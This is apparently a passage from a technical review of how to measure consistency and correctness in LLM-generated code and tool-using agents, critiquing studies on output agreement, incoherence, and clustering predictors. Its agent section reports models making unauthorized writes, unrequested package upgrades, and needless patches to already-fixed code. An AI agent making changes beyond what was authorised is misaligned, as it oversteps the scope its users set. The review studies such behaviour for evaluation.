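SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of different groups

The median groups have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and on the first three inputs every distance is 1/3, so SDE is 0.10. A second version, dominant semantic distance entropy (DSDE), measures only how far the other groups are from the program the user would see. It is 0.17 if that program is A and 0.25 if it is C.

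"Distance" here mostly means how often results differ. Returning 3 instead of 2.5 counts the same as returning 1,000. If no program raises an error, SDE is (1 − pairwise output agreement) × (n−1)/(2n), which is 0.28 × 3/8 for the median programs. In that case, plain output agreement would rank tasks in the same order as SDE.

SDE differs from the other measures in how it treats errors. Two programs that raise the same error on an input have a distance of zero if they also match on every other input, because they are in the same group. If they differ anywhere else, the shared error counts as a difference of 0.6. Ten programs that always crash with the same error would therefore have an SDE of 0, the score for perfect agreement. Yet adding the empty list to the median example raises SDE from 0.10 to 0.14, even though all four programs are correct to raise an error on it.

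He and colleagues tested how well the scores predict failure, using ten programs and ten inputs per task. They report the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where guessing would give 0.5. On LiveCodeBench, this chance was 0.81 to 0.84 for DSDE across four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.65 to 0.74 for the best of three earlier methods. One of the earlier methods has identical results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini in all three columns of the comparison, which may be a copying error, but DSDE's advantage is also large for the other two models.

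The values 0.8 and 0.6 are arbitrary, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Fitting them to each model changed the prediction score by only about 0.01, and made it worse for three of the four models. In a test on 50 tasks, using as many as 1,000 inputs instead of ten made no measurable difference. Ten inputs may be enough to tell a hard task from an easy one, but they are too few to measure agreement on rare cases, since a kind of input that makes up 1% of the total has only about a 10% chance of appearing among ten.

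Exact matching worked badly on BigCodeBench, where programs may have side effects, use random numbers or return any of several valid outputs. He and colleagues instead grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they satisfied. The score was 0.67, lower than on the other benchmarks but better than guessing.

### How far ChatGPT's programs agreed

The best-known measurements of output agreement come from Ouyang and colleagues, who asked models that are now several generations old for five programs per problem. They calculated agreement on the benchmarks' own tests, both across all five programs and between pairs. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 at the default temperature. Text overlap is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the first program.

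| Benchmark | All five agree | Pairwise agreement | Problems with no test on which all five agree | Average share of tests passed | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.09 | 0.27 | 75.76% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| APPS | 0.27 | 0.47 | 51.00% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| HumanEval | 0.39 | 0.67 | 47.56% | 0.63 | 0.42 |

CodeContests and APPS consist largely of competition and interview problems, which are harder than HumanEval's short functions. The programs' behavior and text both varied more on the harder problems. On HumanEval, two programs for the same problem agreed on two thirds of the tests on average, although their texts overlapped by less than half.

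A single failing program can eliminate agreement among all five, so the fourth column doesn't support Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT mostly generates programs "with completely different semantics", meaning different behavior. If four programs are identical and the fifth crashes on every test, there is no test on which all five agree, but six of the ten pairs agree on every test. In the median example, the truncated attempt E alone would reduce all-attempt agreement from 0.67 to 0.

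HumanEval probably contains many cases of this sort. On 65 of its problems (39.63%), one program passed every test and another passed none. Those two programs can't have agreed on any test, so these problems must be among the 78 with no test on which all the programs agreed. ChatGPT therefore wrote at least one fully correct program for at least five sixths of the problems that supposedly show completely different behavior. A program that fails every test of a simple function may well have a mundane defect, such as a missing import or the wrong function name.

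The averages also give a minimum for the average pairwise agreement on the 78 problems with no unanimous tests. When five programs aren't unanimous on a test, at most four of them agree, which makes six pairs out of ten. If all five agree on a share u of a problem's tests, its pairwise agreement is therefore at most 0.6 + 0.4u. The 86 problems with some unanimous tests have an average u of 0.39/0.5244, or 0.74, so their pairwise agreement averages at most 0.90. For the overall average to reach 0.67, the other 78 must average at least 0.42, and they can't exceed 0.6. For APPS and CodeContests, the same calculation gives minimums of only 0.13 and 0.12, so the programs may have differed on most tests there.

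Lowering the temperature made the programs much more alike without making them more correct, as the results on CodeContests show:

| Temperature | All five agree | Pairwise agreement | Text overlap | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

At temperature 0, two programs agreed on 59% of the tests but the average program passed only 15%, so most of the agreement was on wrong answers or matching errors. Ouyang and colleagues recommend a low temperature because it improves consistency with little downside. That advice is reasonable for someone who wants reproducible results, but a low temperature doesn't make any single program more trustworthy.

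At temperature 0, asking ChatGPT to reason through the steps before writing code raised the average share of tests passed from 0.15 to 0.19 but lowered pairwise agreement from 0.59 to 0.50. Agreement may have fallen because longer responses contain more points at which two attempts can diverge. Asking for concise code raised agreement slightly, to 0.63.

GPT-4 had a pairwise agreement of 0.58 at temperature 1 and 0.59 at temperature 0, with almost the same text overlap at both. The small difference is surprising given how much GPT-3.5 changed, and the temperature setting may not have taken effect for GPT-4. The comparison between the two models at temperature 1 is therefore doubtful.

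OpenAI's service could return five programs for a single request. In the study, five programs generated this way at temperature 0 had identical text and an agreement of 1.00, compared with 0.37 for five separate requests. An evaluator who used the cheaper single request would have concluded that the system was perfectly consistent.

### Later studies

Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025) adopted the output equivalence rate for a smaller experiment in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection and Correction*. They had GPT-4 repair 20 faulty Python programs three times at each of three temperatures, and reported rates of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.62 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.

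The rate is defined as the share of inputs on which two programs agree, but the reported figures are success rates. At temperature 0, 42 of the 60 repairs passed, a success rate of 0.70. One problem has a score of 0 because all three of its repairs failed, although the three may have behaved identically.

Verdict agreement can be calculated from the published counts. At temperature 0, the three repairs had the same verdict on 13 of the 20 problems, and one of the three pairs agreed on each of the other seven, for an average of 0.77. At temperature 0.5, the average rose slightly to 0.80, while the success rate fell. With only three repairs of 20 programs, neither change is large enough to mean much, but the figures don't support the claim that the model's repairs became less stable in function between those two temperatures.

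Er and colleagues also misreport the earlier study. They write that ChatGPT gave "bit-for-bit identical solutions" on 24.24%, 49.00% and 52.44% of the problems in the three benchmarks. Those figures are the shares of problems for which all five programs produced the same output on at least one test. The programs could still differ on every other test and in every line of code.

More recent models seem to agree far more often on easy problems. For each HumanEval problem, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) ran one program from each of four models on an average of 24.5 inputs. All four programs had the same signature on 147 of the 164 problems, so they agreed on at least 90% of inputs on average, compared with 39% for GPT-3.5's five attempts. The two studies used different numbers of programs, different inputs and different ways of extracting code, and the newer one compared different models rather than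 repeated attempts by one model. Still, repeated attempts by each model probably don't vary much more than programs from different models do. HumanEval is now too easy to reveal much inconsistency, so a repeat of the ChatGPT study would need harder problems.

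## What agreement says about correctness

Someone who asks a model for new code often has no oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct, such as a test suite or a reference program. Checking whether repeated attempts agree can partly replace one. If two programs return different medians for the same list, at least one is wrong, but both could be wrong even if they return the same median.

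Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used disagreement to set a lower limit on the error rate. They define incoherence as the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a randomly drawn input. The error rate is the probability that one generated program gives a wrong output on such an input. If every input has exactly one correct output, then:

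incoherence ≤ 2 × error rate

The proof is short:

1. Draw two programs and an input. If the two outputs differ, at least one of them differs from the correct output.
2. The probability of a disagreement is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one of the programs is wrong.
3. That probability is at most the sum of each program's probability of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model and prompt, so the sum is twice the error rate.

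Suppose an evaluator draws two programs independently from A–D for the median task. On [1, 2, 3, 4], only A and B return the same result, so the two draws agree with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375, and differ with probability 0.625. They always agree on the other two lists, so incoherence is 0.625/3, or 0.21. Half the programs are wrong on one list out of three, so the error rate is 0.17, and incoherence is within the limit of twice that rate, or 0.33. An evaluator who knew only the incoherence could conclude that the error rate is at least half of it, or 0.10.

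Output agreement among these programs was 0.72, which would put incoherence at 0.28 instead of 0.21. The lower figure comes from drawing two of the four programs independently, which compares a program with itself a quarter of the time. Two new attempts would be separate programs, so 0.28 is the better estimate of how often their outputs would differ.

When programs rarely agree, a slightly different argument gives a much stronger lower bound on the error rate. Two correct programs must agree, so two generated programs agree with probability at least (1 − error rate)². The error rate is therefore at least 1 − √(1 − incoherence). For the median programs, this gives 0.11, barely above the 0.10 from the earlier argument. With an incoherence of 0.9, it gives 0.68 instead of 0.45.

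Incoherence sets no upper limit on the error rate. If every attempt had returned program C, incoherence would be 0 and the error rate would be 0.33.

### How many draws an estimate needs

The published version of the work, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026), states how many draws are enough to estimate incoherence to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

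ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its true value. Without the ε², a precise estimate would need no more draws than a rough one. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 draws and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. Detecting an incoherence of 5% takes only 59 draws, as does detecting a fault that appears in 5% of attempts.

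Each draw consists of two new programs and a new input, so 738 draws would require 1,476 programs. To save money, Valentin and colleagues generated ten programs per task and reused them with 1,000 inputs. The guarantee therefore covers only those ten programs, not everything the model might write. If a model produces a faulty variant in 5% of attempts, a batch of ten has a 60% chance of containing none, and testing more inputs can't reveal a variant missing from the batch. Their method can also pair a program with itself, which makes the reported incoherence about 10% too low on average.

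### The experiment on 16 models

The experiment covered 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, at temperature 0.6 on HumanEval and 426 hand-checked tasks from MBPP. A fuzzer made the inputs by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. Both benchmarks include reference programs, so the researchers could check how well incoherence predicted real errors.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
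|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 11% |
| Incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Share of tasks with errors on which programs also disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error rate on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |
| Rank correlation with the oracle's ranking of models | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Disagreement therefore detected about two thirds of the tasks with errors. Incoherence is much weaker as an estimate of how large the errors are. Half the average incoherence on MBPP is 6%, a fifth of the actual error rate.

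Agreement was also weaker evidence of correctness for the more consistent models. Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 21.4% on HumanEval, which fell to 2.6% on tasks where its programs never disagreed. For Claude 4 Opus, the figures were 6.3% and 6.0%, so knowing that its programs agreed barely changed the estimated chance of an error. Disagreement exposed only 30% of the tasks on which Claude made errors, compared with 92% for Llama. If newer models are even more consistent, the average of two thirds is probably too high for them.

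Valentin and colleagues conclude from the rank correlations that incoherence can reliably replace an oracle when comparing models. They rank models by the number of tasks with any error and the number with any disagreement. Ranking them instead by average error rate and average incoherence, which the paper also lists, gives correlations of only 0.57 on MBPP and 0.88 on HumanEval. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick had the third-lowest incoherence but only the eleventh-lowest error rate. Ranking by incoherence may be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it could easily put two similar models in the wrong order.

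### Why more variation finds more errors

Generating more programs makes a disagreement more likely. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's tasks with errors that disagreement detected, and the cost of generating the MBPP programs.

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval | Cost for MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | $1.76 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | $4.40 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | $8.81 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.83 | $22.03 |
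| 50 | 0.81 | 0.82 | $43.95 |

Raising the temperature had a similar effect and took almost no extra compute. With ten programs per task, detection on MBPP rose from 0.54 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.81 at 1.0. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 helped less, raising detection only from 0.68 to 0.74.

Some of the improvement at high temperature may come from new errors. A higher temperature can cause a model to fail occasionally on tasks that it would otherwise solve every time, and these failures are easy to detect. Suppose that 100 tasks have errors at the low temperature and that disagreement detects 54 of them. If the higher temperature added errors on 142 more tasks, all of them detected, the detection rate would rise to 0.81 even with no further detections among the original 100. That many new errors seems unlikely, so the higher temperature probably exposes some of the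 old ones too. Finding out how many would require following the same tasks across temperatures.

These results show that a low temperature raises the consistency score by making programs agree, but also hides errors that more varied attempts would reveal. It therefore makes sense to measure consistency at the settings users will have, then generate a separate, more varied batch to look for errors. A disagreement in the second batch proves only that at least one program in that batch is wrong. To check whether the users' version fails too, the evaluator should work out the right answer for the input that caused the disagreement and run the users' version on it.

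### When a disagreement is not an error

Valentin and colleagues state that error detection based on incoherence never produces false positives. This follows from their assumption that each input has one correct output. Their experiment couldn't have contradicted the claim, apart from small differences in which inputs they sampled, because two programs that disagree can't both match the same reference program. Outside the experiment, the assumption can fail in at least three ways.

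Repeated attempts can disagree because the task is ambiguous. For example, a request for the "middle value" of a list doesn't specify what to return when the list has an even length. The disagreement is still useful because it shows that the request needs clarifying, but it would be wrong to count it as a mistake by the model.

A clear task can also have several valid outputs. A function that returns the most common number in a list may return either 1 or 2 for [1, 1, 2, 2]. A model whose programs returned each half the time would have an incoherence of 0.5 on that input and an error rate of 0. The evaluator can check whether each output is valid instead of whether the outputs are equal, but this requires a partial oracle, which may not exist.

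Invalid inputs are probably the most common problem with a fuzzer. One alteration in the experiment deletes an element from a list, which turns [5] into an empty list. A and B then raise different exceptions, but neither is wrong. The evaluator can prevent such cases by specifying which inputs the task allows and discarding the rest before running the programs.

Even when the assumption holds, a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. If nine of ten attempts are correct, the tenth can cause a disagreement, but a user who received one of the other nine has a working program. The detection rates above count tasks rather than programs, so they don't support the paper's claim that the method identifies about two thirds of incorrect programs.

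### Errors that every attempt repeats

Incoherence can't reveal an error that all the attempts share. In statistics, this shared error corresponds to bias, and scatter between attempts corresponds to variance. The published averages are enough to estimate how much of the error is shared.

On each input, the programs return their most common output with some probability p. Whatever one program returns, another matches it with probability at most p, so the incoherence on that input is at least 1 − p. If the most common output is correct, the error rate is 1 − p, which is no greater than the incoherence. These inputs therefore contribute at most the average incoherence to the overall error rate. Any error beyond that must come from inputs where the most common output is wrong.

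| Model and benchmark | Error rate | Incoherence | Minimum share of error where the most common output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models, MBPP | 30.1% | 12.0% | 60% |
| Average of 16 models, HumanEval | 10.5% | 5.6% | 47% |
| Claude 4 Opus, MBPP | 27.2% | 5.8% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Opus, HumanEval | 6.3% | 0.7% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 40.2% | 29.8% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 21.4% | 19.5% | 9% |

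Most of Claude 4 Opus's errors were therefore not random, so a majority vote would not correct them. Some may not be errors at all. All 16 models had error rates between 23% and 40% on MBPP, which is high for short, basic problems. The fuzzer may have produced many inputs that the task descriptions don't cover, on which the reference program's output is arbitrary. The models would then agree with one another but be marked wrong.

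*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found a similar pattern in the answers of language models more generally. It defines a self-consistent error as the same incorrect response repeated across several random samples. As models grew larger, inconsistent errors became much less common, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased. All four types of detection method it tested had serious difficulty detecting self-consistent errors.

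One cause of agreement on wrong code is a shared misreading of the request. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* reports four HumanEval tasks on which most of GPT-4o's programs behaved in the same wrong way. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each request, the model solved all four with high agreement. Rewording the request is a practical test for this cause, but choosing the right sentence requires knowing what the model misread.

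Common bugs are another cause. Program C contains the usual mistake of taking the element at position `len(s)//2` whatever the length of the list, and a model could easily write that line every time. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program must go through a list backward until it has collected every number from 1 to k. Three programs by the small model Qwen3-8B did this in different ways but contained the same counting error.

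A model may also repeat a solution that it memorised in training. Suppose a request defines the median of an even-length list as the lower middle value. A model trained on many ordinary median functions might average the two middle values on every attempt. An evaluator could test for memorisation by changing one detail of a well-known task and checking whether the programs still solve the original version. Without such a test, the evaluator can't distinguish a memorised solution from a misreading of the request.

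The functional clustering study also sorted the LiveCodeBench tasks on which the largest group of programs was wrong. Out of 219 tasks, 14 involved a missed constraint, 17 a wrong algorithm, and 22 an incomplete program or a simple slip. In the largest category, with 52 tasks, the programs were too slow. Programs can agree on every output even when they all exceed the time limit, so it is worth checking running times separately.

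### Four predictors of correctness

Researchers have built several predictors of correctness on the idea that correct programs tend to agree. These predictors differ mainly in how they determine whether two programs behave alike.

Functional clustering groups programs by their outputs and returns one only if the largest group's share reaches a threshold. On LiveCodeBench, the study generated 100 programs per task, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude 3 Haiku. A randomly chosen program was correct about 35% of the time. With a threshold set to allow 2% errors, the method answered 36.8% of the tasks. That figure excludes seven tasks with several valid outputs, and including them lowers it to 31.1%. With those seven excluded, always returning a program from the largest group would have solved 50.9% of the tasks, so keeping errors low means withholding many correct programs.

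At a stricter threshold of 0.57, the method made no errors but answered only 33 tasks (15.6%). The researchers chose the thresholds using the same tasks on which they report results. Even if they had fixed this threshold in advance, 33 answers without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

The method's mathematical guarantee covers how common a behavior is, not whether it is correct. With 100 programs and a threshold of 0.57, the paper's formula puts the chance of accepting a behavior whose true share is 0.37 at no more than about 0.03%. A wrong behavior that appears in every attempt has a share of 1, so it always passes.

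Symbolic clustering is meant to avoid depending on a particular set of inputs. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) used symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of specific values and works out which conditions lead to each result. They used a tool called CrossHair to search for an input on which two programs differ. If it found none within ten seconds, they put the two programs in the same group.

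On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the uncertainty score computed from five GPT-3.5 programs per task had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed. The model's own probability for its top answer had a correlation of only 0.17. When Sharma and David used the score to decide which programs to accept, 81.2% of the decisions were right, compared with 36.5% for the model's probability. They had removed some incorrect programs to make the numbers of correct and incorrect programs more equal. If those numbers were close, guessing would be right about half the time, so the model's probability was a very weak baseline.

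The paper's score adds up −log p over the groups without weighting each term by p, so it is not the ordinary entropy. In one example, three groups have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The score is 7.4, which the paper interprets as high uncertainty, but the ordinary entropy in the same units is about 0.002, which indicates near certainty. The paper also gives its false positive rate as 0.02% in one place and 0.01% in another, but a single false positive among at most 831 problems would be at least 0.12%. The percent sign may be a mistake, in which case the rate is about 1%.

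Functional entropy is calculated without running the programs. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would always give the same output, grouped the programs by its answers, and calculated the entropy of the groups. They generated 11 programs per task with each of five models from OpenAI and Google. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5.

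| Predictor | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Entropy of the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | not available |
| Model's own judgment of its answer | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

Functional entropy and two close variants performed best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The advantage is clear for Python but disappears for Java, where functional entropy and CodeBLEU both average 0.67 across the five models. Textual consistency can therefore be a useful sign of correctness when the code can't be run.

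The judge rarely grouped programs that behaved differently, and at least 93% of the programs in its groups belonged together. It more often separated equivalent programs, which makes the score understate their agreement. This error affected 10–18% of Python responses and perhaps as many as 45% of SQL responses. Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the code whenever good tests and a reliable environment exist, and recommend functional entropy for cases such as queries to a private database.

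The last predictor pools programs from more than one model. Wei and colleagues generated 12 programs per LiveCodeBench problem, either all from one model or six from each of two. They grouped the programs by their outputs on generated inputs and calculated the entropy of the groups.

| Predictor | Programs per task | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional clustering | 100 | 2% errors when answering 36.8% of tasks | About 65% errors when answering all tasks |
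| Symbolic clustering | 5 | Correlation of −0.56 with tests passed | 0.17 for the model's probability |
| Functional entropy | 11 | 0.83–0.86 on Python | 0.77–0.80 for the least certain token |
| Two-model ensemble | 12 | Correlation of −0.71 with tests passed | −0.60 for gpt-oss-20B alone |

These results come from different models and tasks, so the table can't show which predictor is best. But Wei and colleagues compared several ways of grouping the same programs. Grouping by output gave the strongest correlation with correctness, and symbolic execution generally gave a much weaker one. Symbolic execution sometimes explored inputs that the task didn't allow, such as negative array lengths, and it often ran out of time on complex programs and then treated them as equivalent. If an evaluator can run the code, comparing outputs on valid inputs is simpler and probably more accurate than symbolic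 execution.

### Whether several models share the same errors

Using a second model reduces shared errors, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Wei and colleagues examined easy LiveCodeBench problems on which at least three of six programs were wrong. When all six programs came from one model, at least five had the same wrong behavior on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the figure fell to 6%.

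Part of that drop is automatic, because when one model solves a problem and the other fails, at most three of the six programs can share an error. The 6% therefore doesn't measure how often two models make different mistakes on a problem that neither can solve. The distinction matters less for detecting errors, because the programs disagree whether only one model fails or both fail in different ways.

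Pairing models from different families strengthened the correlation between entropy and correctness more than pairing models from the same family. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B strengthened it from −0.60 to −0.71, which was also better than the −0.67 of Qwen3-Coder-30B alone. Pairing Qwen3-14B with its smaller relative Qwen3-8B improved it only from −0.69 to −0.70. Pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B improved it from −0.67 to −0.74, but this only matched GLM4-9B alone.

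The improvement was larger when the score was used to decide which programs to accept. A threshold that let through 5% of the failures also let through 18% of the correct programs with Qwen3-Coder-30B's own entropy, and 49% with the two-model entropy. For the single model, allowing 10% of failures instead of 5% exactly doubled the share of correct programs accepted. This would happen if more than 10% of its failures had an entropy of 0, because no threshold can separate those from correct programs that also have an entropy of 0. Adding the second model broke many of these ties.

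A second model also makes disagreements harder to interpret. Two programs can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so the probability that they disagree is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. If a strong model is wrong 5% of the time and a weak one 40%, they could disagree on up to 45% of inputs, mostly because of the weak one. It is therefore better to choose a second model of similar ability from another developer than a much weaker one. Even then, both models may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, so someone still has to work out the right answer for a few inputs by hand.

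## Repeated attempts by agents that use tools

An agent calls tools to search a repository, edit files, run commands or send requests to other systems, and reads each result before choosing the next call. The finite element study included such agents but scored only the function they submitted. An agent's final text is usually a patch, which lists the lines it added and removed. An evaluator can also compare agents' paths (their sequences of tool calls) and end states (everything that has changed in the files, databases and outside services when the agent stops).

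Suppose a repository contains program C, the median function that returns the upper middle value. Three attempts to fix it all pass the tests:

| Attempt | Path | New median function | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search, read, edit, test | A | none |
| 2 | read, edit, test | A | reformatted `utils.py` |
| 3 | search, read, install, edit, test | B | a newer version of NumPy |

All three verdicts agree and both new functions are correct, but the end states have much less in common. The evaluator can compare the lists of changes by Jaccard similarity, as with tokens. Attempts 1 and 2 made two distinct changes between them and share one, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Attempt 3 shares no changes with the others, so the average over the three pairs is 0.17.

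### Resetting the environment

If an attempt starts with the files left by the previous one, the agent may find the bug already fixed. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) avoided this by running the agent's actions in an isolated container with a fresh copy of the repository. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup for business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. The software restores the original database and opens a separate session for every attempt, so attempts don't share database rows, cached data or side effects.

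A coding agent can change more than the repository. It may install packages, edit settings, write notes that a later session will read, or leave a program running. The following procedure covers these cases:

1. Save a snapshot of the repository, packages, settings and databases, and start every attempt from a new copy.
2. Replace outside services with simulated ones that record each request. Nobody can reset an email that the agent has really sent.
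3. When the agent stops, end its processes and compare the whole environment with the snapshot. The command `git diff` is not enough, because it leaves out new files that git isn't tracking.
4. Make the same comparison for a copy that no agent has touched. Logs and timestamps that change there too are background noise.
5. Run the hidden tests on another copy, so that files the tests create don't count as the agent's.

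Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts and solved 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. The models therefore differed by about 9 percentage points in their success rate per attempt, but by about 30 points in the share of tasks they solved every time.

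### Side effects that the tests miss

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a common way to score agents, called final-state evaluation, in which an attempt succeeds if it ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target. Some benchmarks check less. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested state exists, but not that everything else stayed the same, so an agent that creates the right record and a duplicate succeeds. The tests in a code repository usually have the same gap. In the median example, the tests would pass whether or not the agent upgraded NumPy.

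*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such extra changes on 201 simulated email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task has a list of authorized writes (calls that change something). After an attempt, a program replays the agent's successful writes on the initial state, checks whether the goal holds, and flags every write that isn't on the list.

Of the attempts that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized write. This figure includes tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. Those tasks set no conditions on the final state, so every attempt at them counts as meeting the goal. On the other tasks the share was 4.1%, which is the better estimate of how often a successful agent also makes an unauthorized write. Each of 11 models tried each task only once, so the results can't show whether an agent would repeat the same unauthorized write.

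For coding agents, the paper suggests specifying which files the agent may change and finding what it changed with a diff of the files before and after it runs. A log of tool calls would be less reliable because one shell command can change many files without naming them. The log is still worth keeping because the diff won't show that an agent deleted a file and later restored it.

Unneeded edits may be common. Mehta gave four models bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. The models submitted a patch anyway in 60–90% of attempts. Some of these patches may have been harmless, since Mehta counted any non-empty patch.

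An agent that makes the same unrequested package upgrade on every attempt has consistent end states, so agreement between end states is not enough to show robustness. The evaluator should also report the share of successful attempts that made an unrequested change, which is two out of three in the median example.

### Tool sequences and correctness

If consistent paths correlated with correct results, an evaluator could use consistency to judge agents without an oracle. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Six models attempted each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces (records of tool calls). The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

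Tool sequence similarity, the structural score, is the average edit similarity between the sequences of tool names in each pair of attempts at a task. In the median example, inserting one call into path 2 produces path 1, which has four calls, so the pair scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Paths 1 and 3 score 0.80 and paths 2 and 3 score 0.60, for a mean of 0.72.

A second score, argument consistency, is the average Jaccard similarity between the arguments (inputs) of the calls at each step. Yagubyan found a mean of 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, and concluded that agents follow a stable procedure but vary the details.

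Part of that gap comes from the formulas. Argument consistency compares calls at the same position in each path and scores a step 0 if the tools differ. Paths 1 and 2 use different tools at every step until path 2 ends, so their argument consistency is 0 even if they read the same file and make the same edit. The edit distance, by contrast, counts the missing search only once.

Correctness was 90.2% when tool sequences were consistent and 61.2% when they were not. The paper describes this as a split at the median score, but one of its figures shows almost the same rates, 90% and 61%, for the top and bottom thirds, with 77% in the middle. Both descriptions could be true only if correctness jumped near the median. More likely, the 90.2% and 61.2% rates leave out the middle third, which makes the contrast look stronger.

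The correlation between structural score and correctness was 0.32, with a p-value of 0.005. These values are consistent with a sample of about 76 combinations of model and task. The study had 114, so the analysis may have left some out.

Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness (r = 0.12), and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign". But with about 76 combinations, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.34, which includes the 0.32 found for tool sequences. It is even less certain that this variation is benign for coding agents, because the argument of an edit call is the new code itself, so two attempts with identical tool sequences can write entirely different programs.

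The final answers matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases overall, though two models slightly exceeded 5%. Exact matching is a very strict test for a written summary, so the low rate is weak evidence of whether the agents did the same thing.

### Whether difficulty explains the association

Task difficulty could explain much of the relation between tool sequences and correctness. Suppose an easy task has a structural score of 0.95 and a success rate of 95%, and a hard one has 0.70 and 60%. Pooling the two tasks creates an association between structural score and success even if, within each task, an unusual sequence succeeds as often as a common one. The analysis also pools models, and a weak model could be both less consistent and less accurate. Llama 3.3 70B had a structural score of 0.71, while the other five models scored at least 0.87.

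Some of the association also comes from the scoring rule, which counts an attempt as correct only if the agent used every required tool. If one attempt in ten skips a required tool, that attempt fails and also lowers the structural score.

A fairer test would compare attempts by the same model at the same task, to see whether attempts that depart from the most common sequence fail more often. Yagubyan's data would allow this, since it includes ten attempts for every combination. Until someone runs that comparison, the structural score is at best a rough indicator of which tasks are hard for an agent. The published results don't justify the paper's advice to flag any single run whose first two calls differ from a reference.

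The paper also reports that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps. Even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so most attempts had few later steps in which to diverge.

### Steps, commands and patches

Mehta measured three kinds of consistency in coding agents. Four models made five attempts each at 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in Python projects. Mehta used the coefficient of variation to measure how much the number of steps varied. A task counts as resolved if the patch passes the project's tests.

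| Model | Average steps | Variation in steps | Command similarity | Patch similarity | Submitted a patch | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.3 | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 97% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 100% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 70% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 99% | 18% |

Step counts are easy to collect but a poor substitute for comparing what the agent did. Across the 200 combinations of model and task, variation in step count had a correlation of only 0.14 with differences between commands, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. It had no positive correlation with differences between patches.

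The paper calls Claude "the most consistent in product", meaning its patches, and cites its similarity of 0.13. "Most" is almost certainly a slip for "least", because higher values in the paper's table mean more consistency and Claude's is the lowest of the four. The paper also notes in the same sentence that Claude reached the fix through different edits, which agrees with the table. Claude therefore had the steadiest step counts, the least similar patches and the highest success rate.

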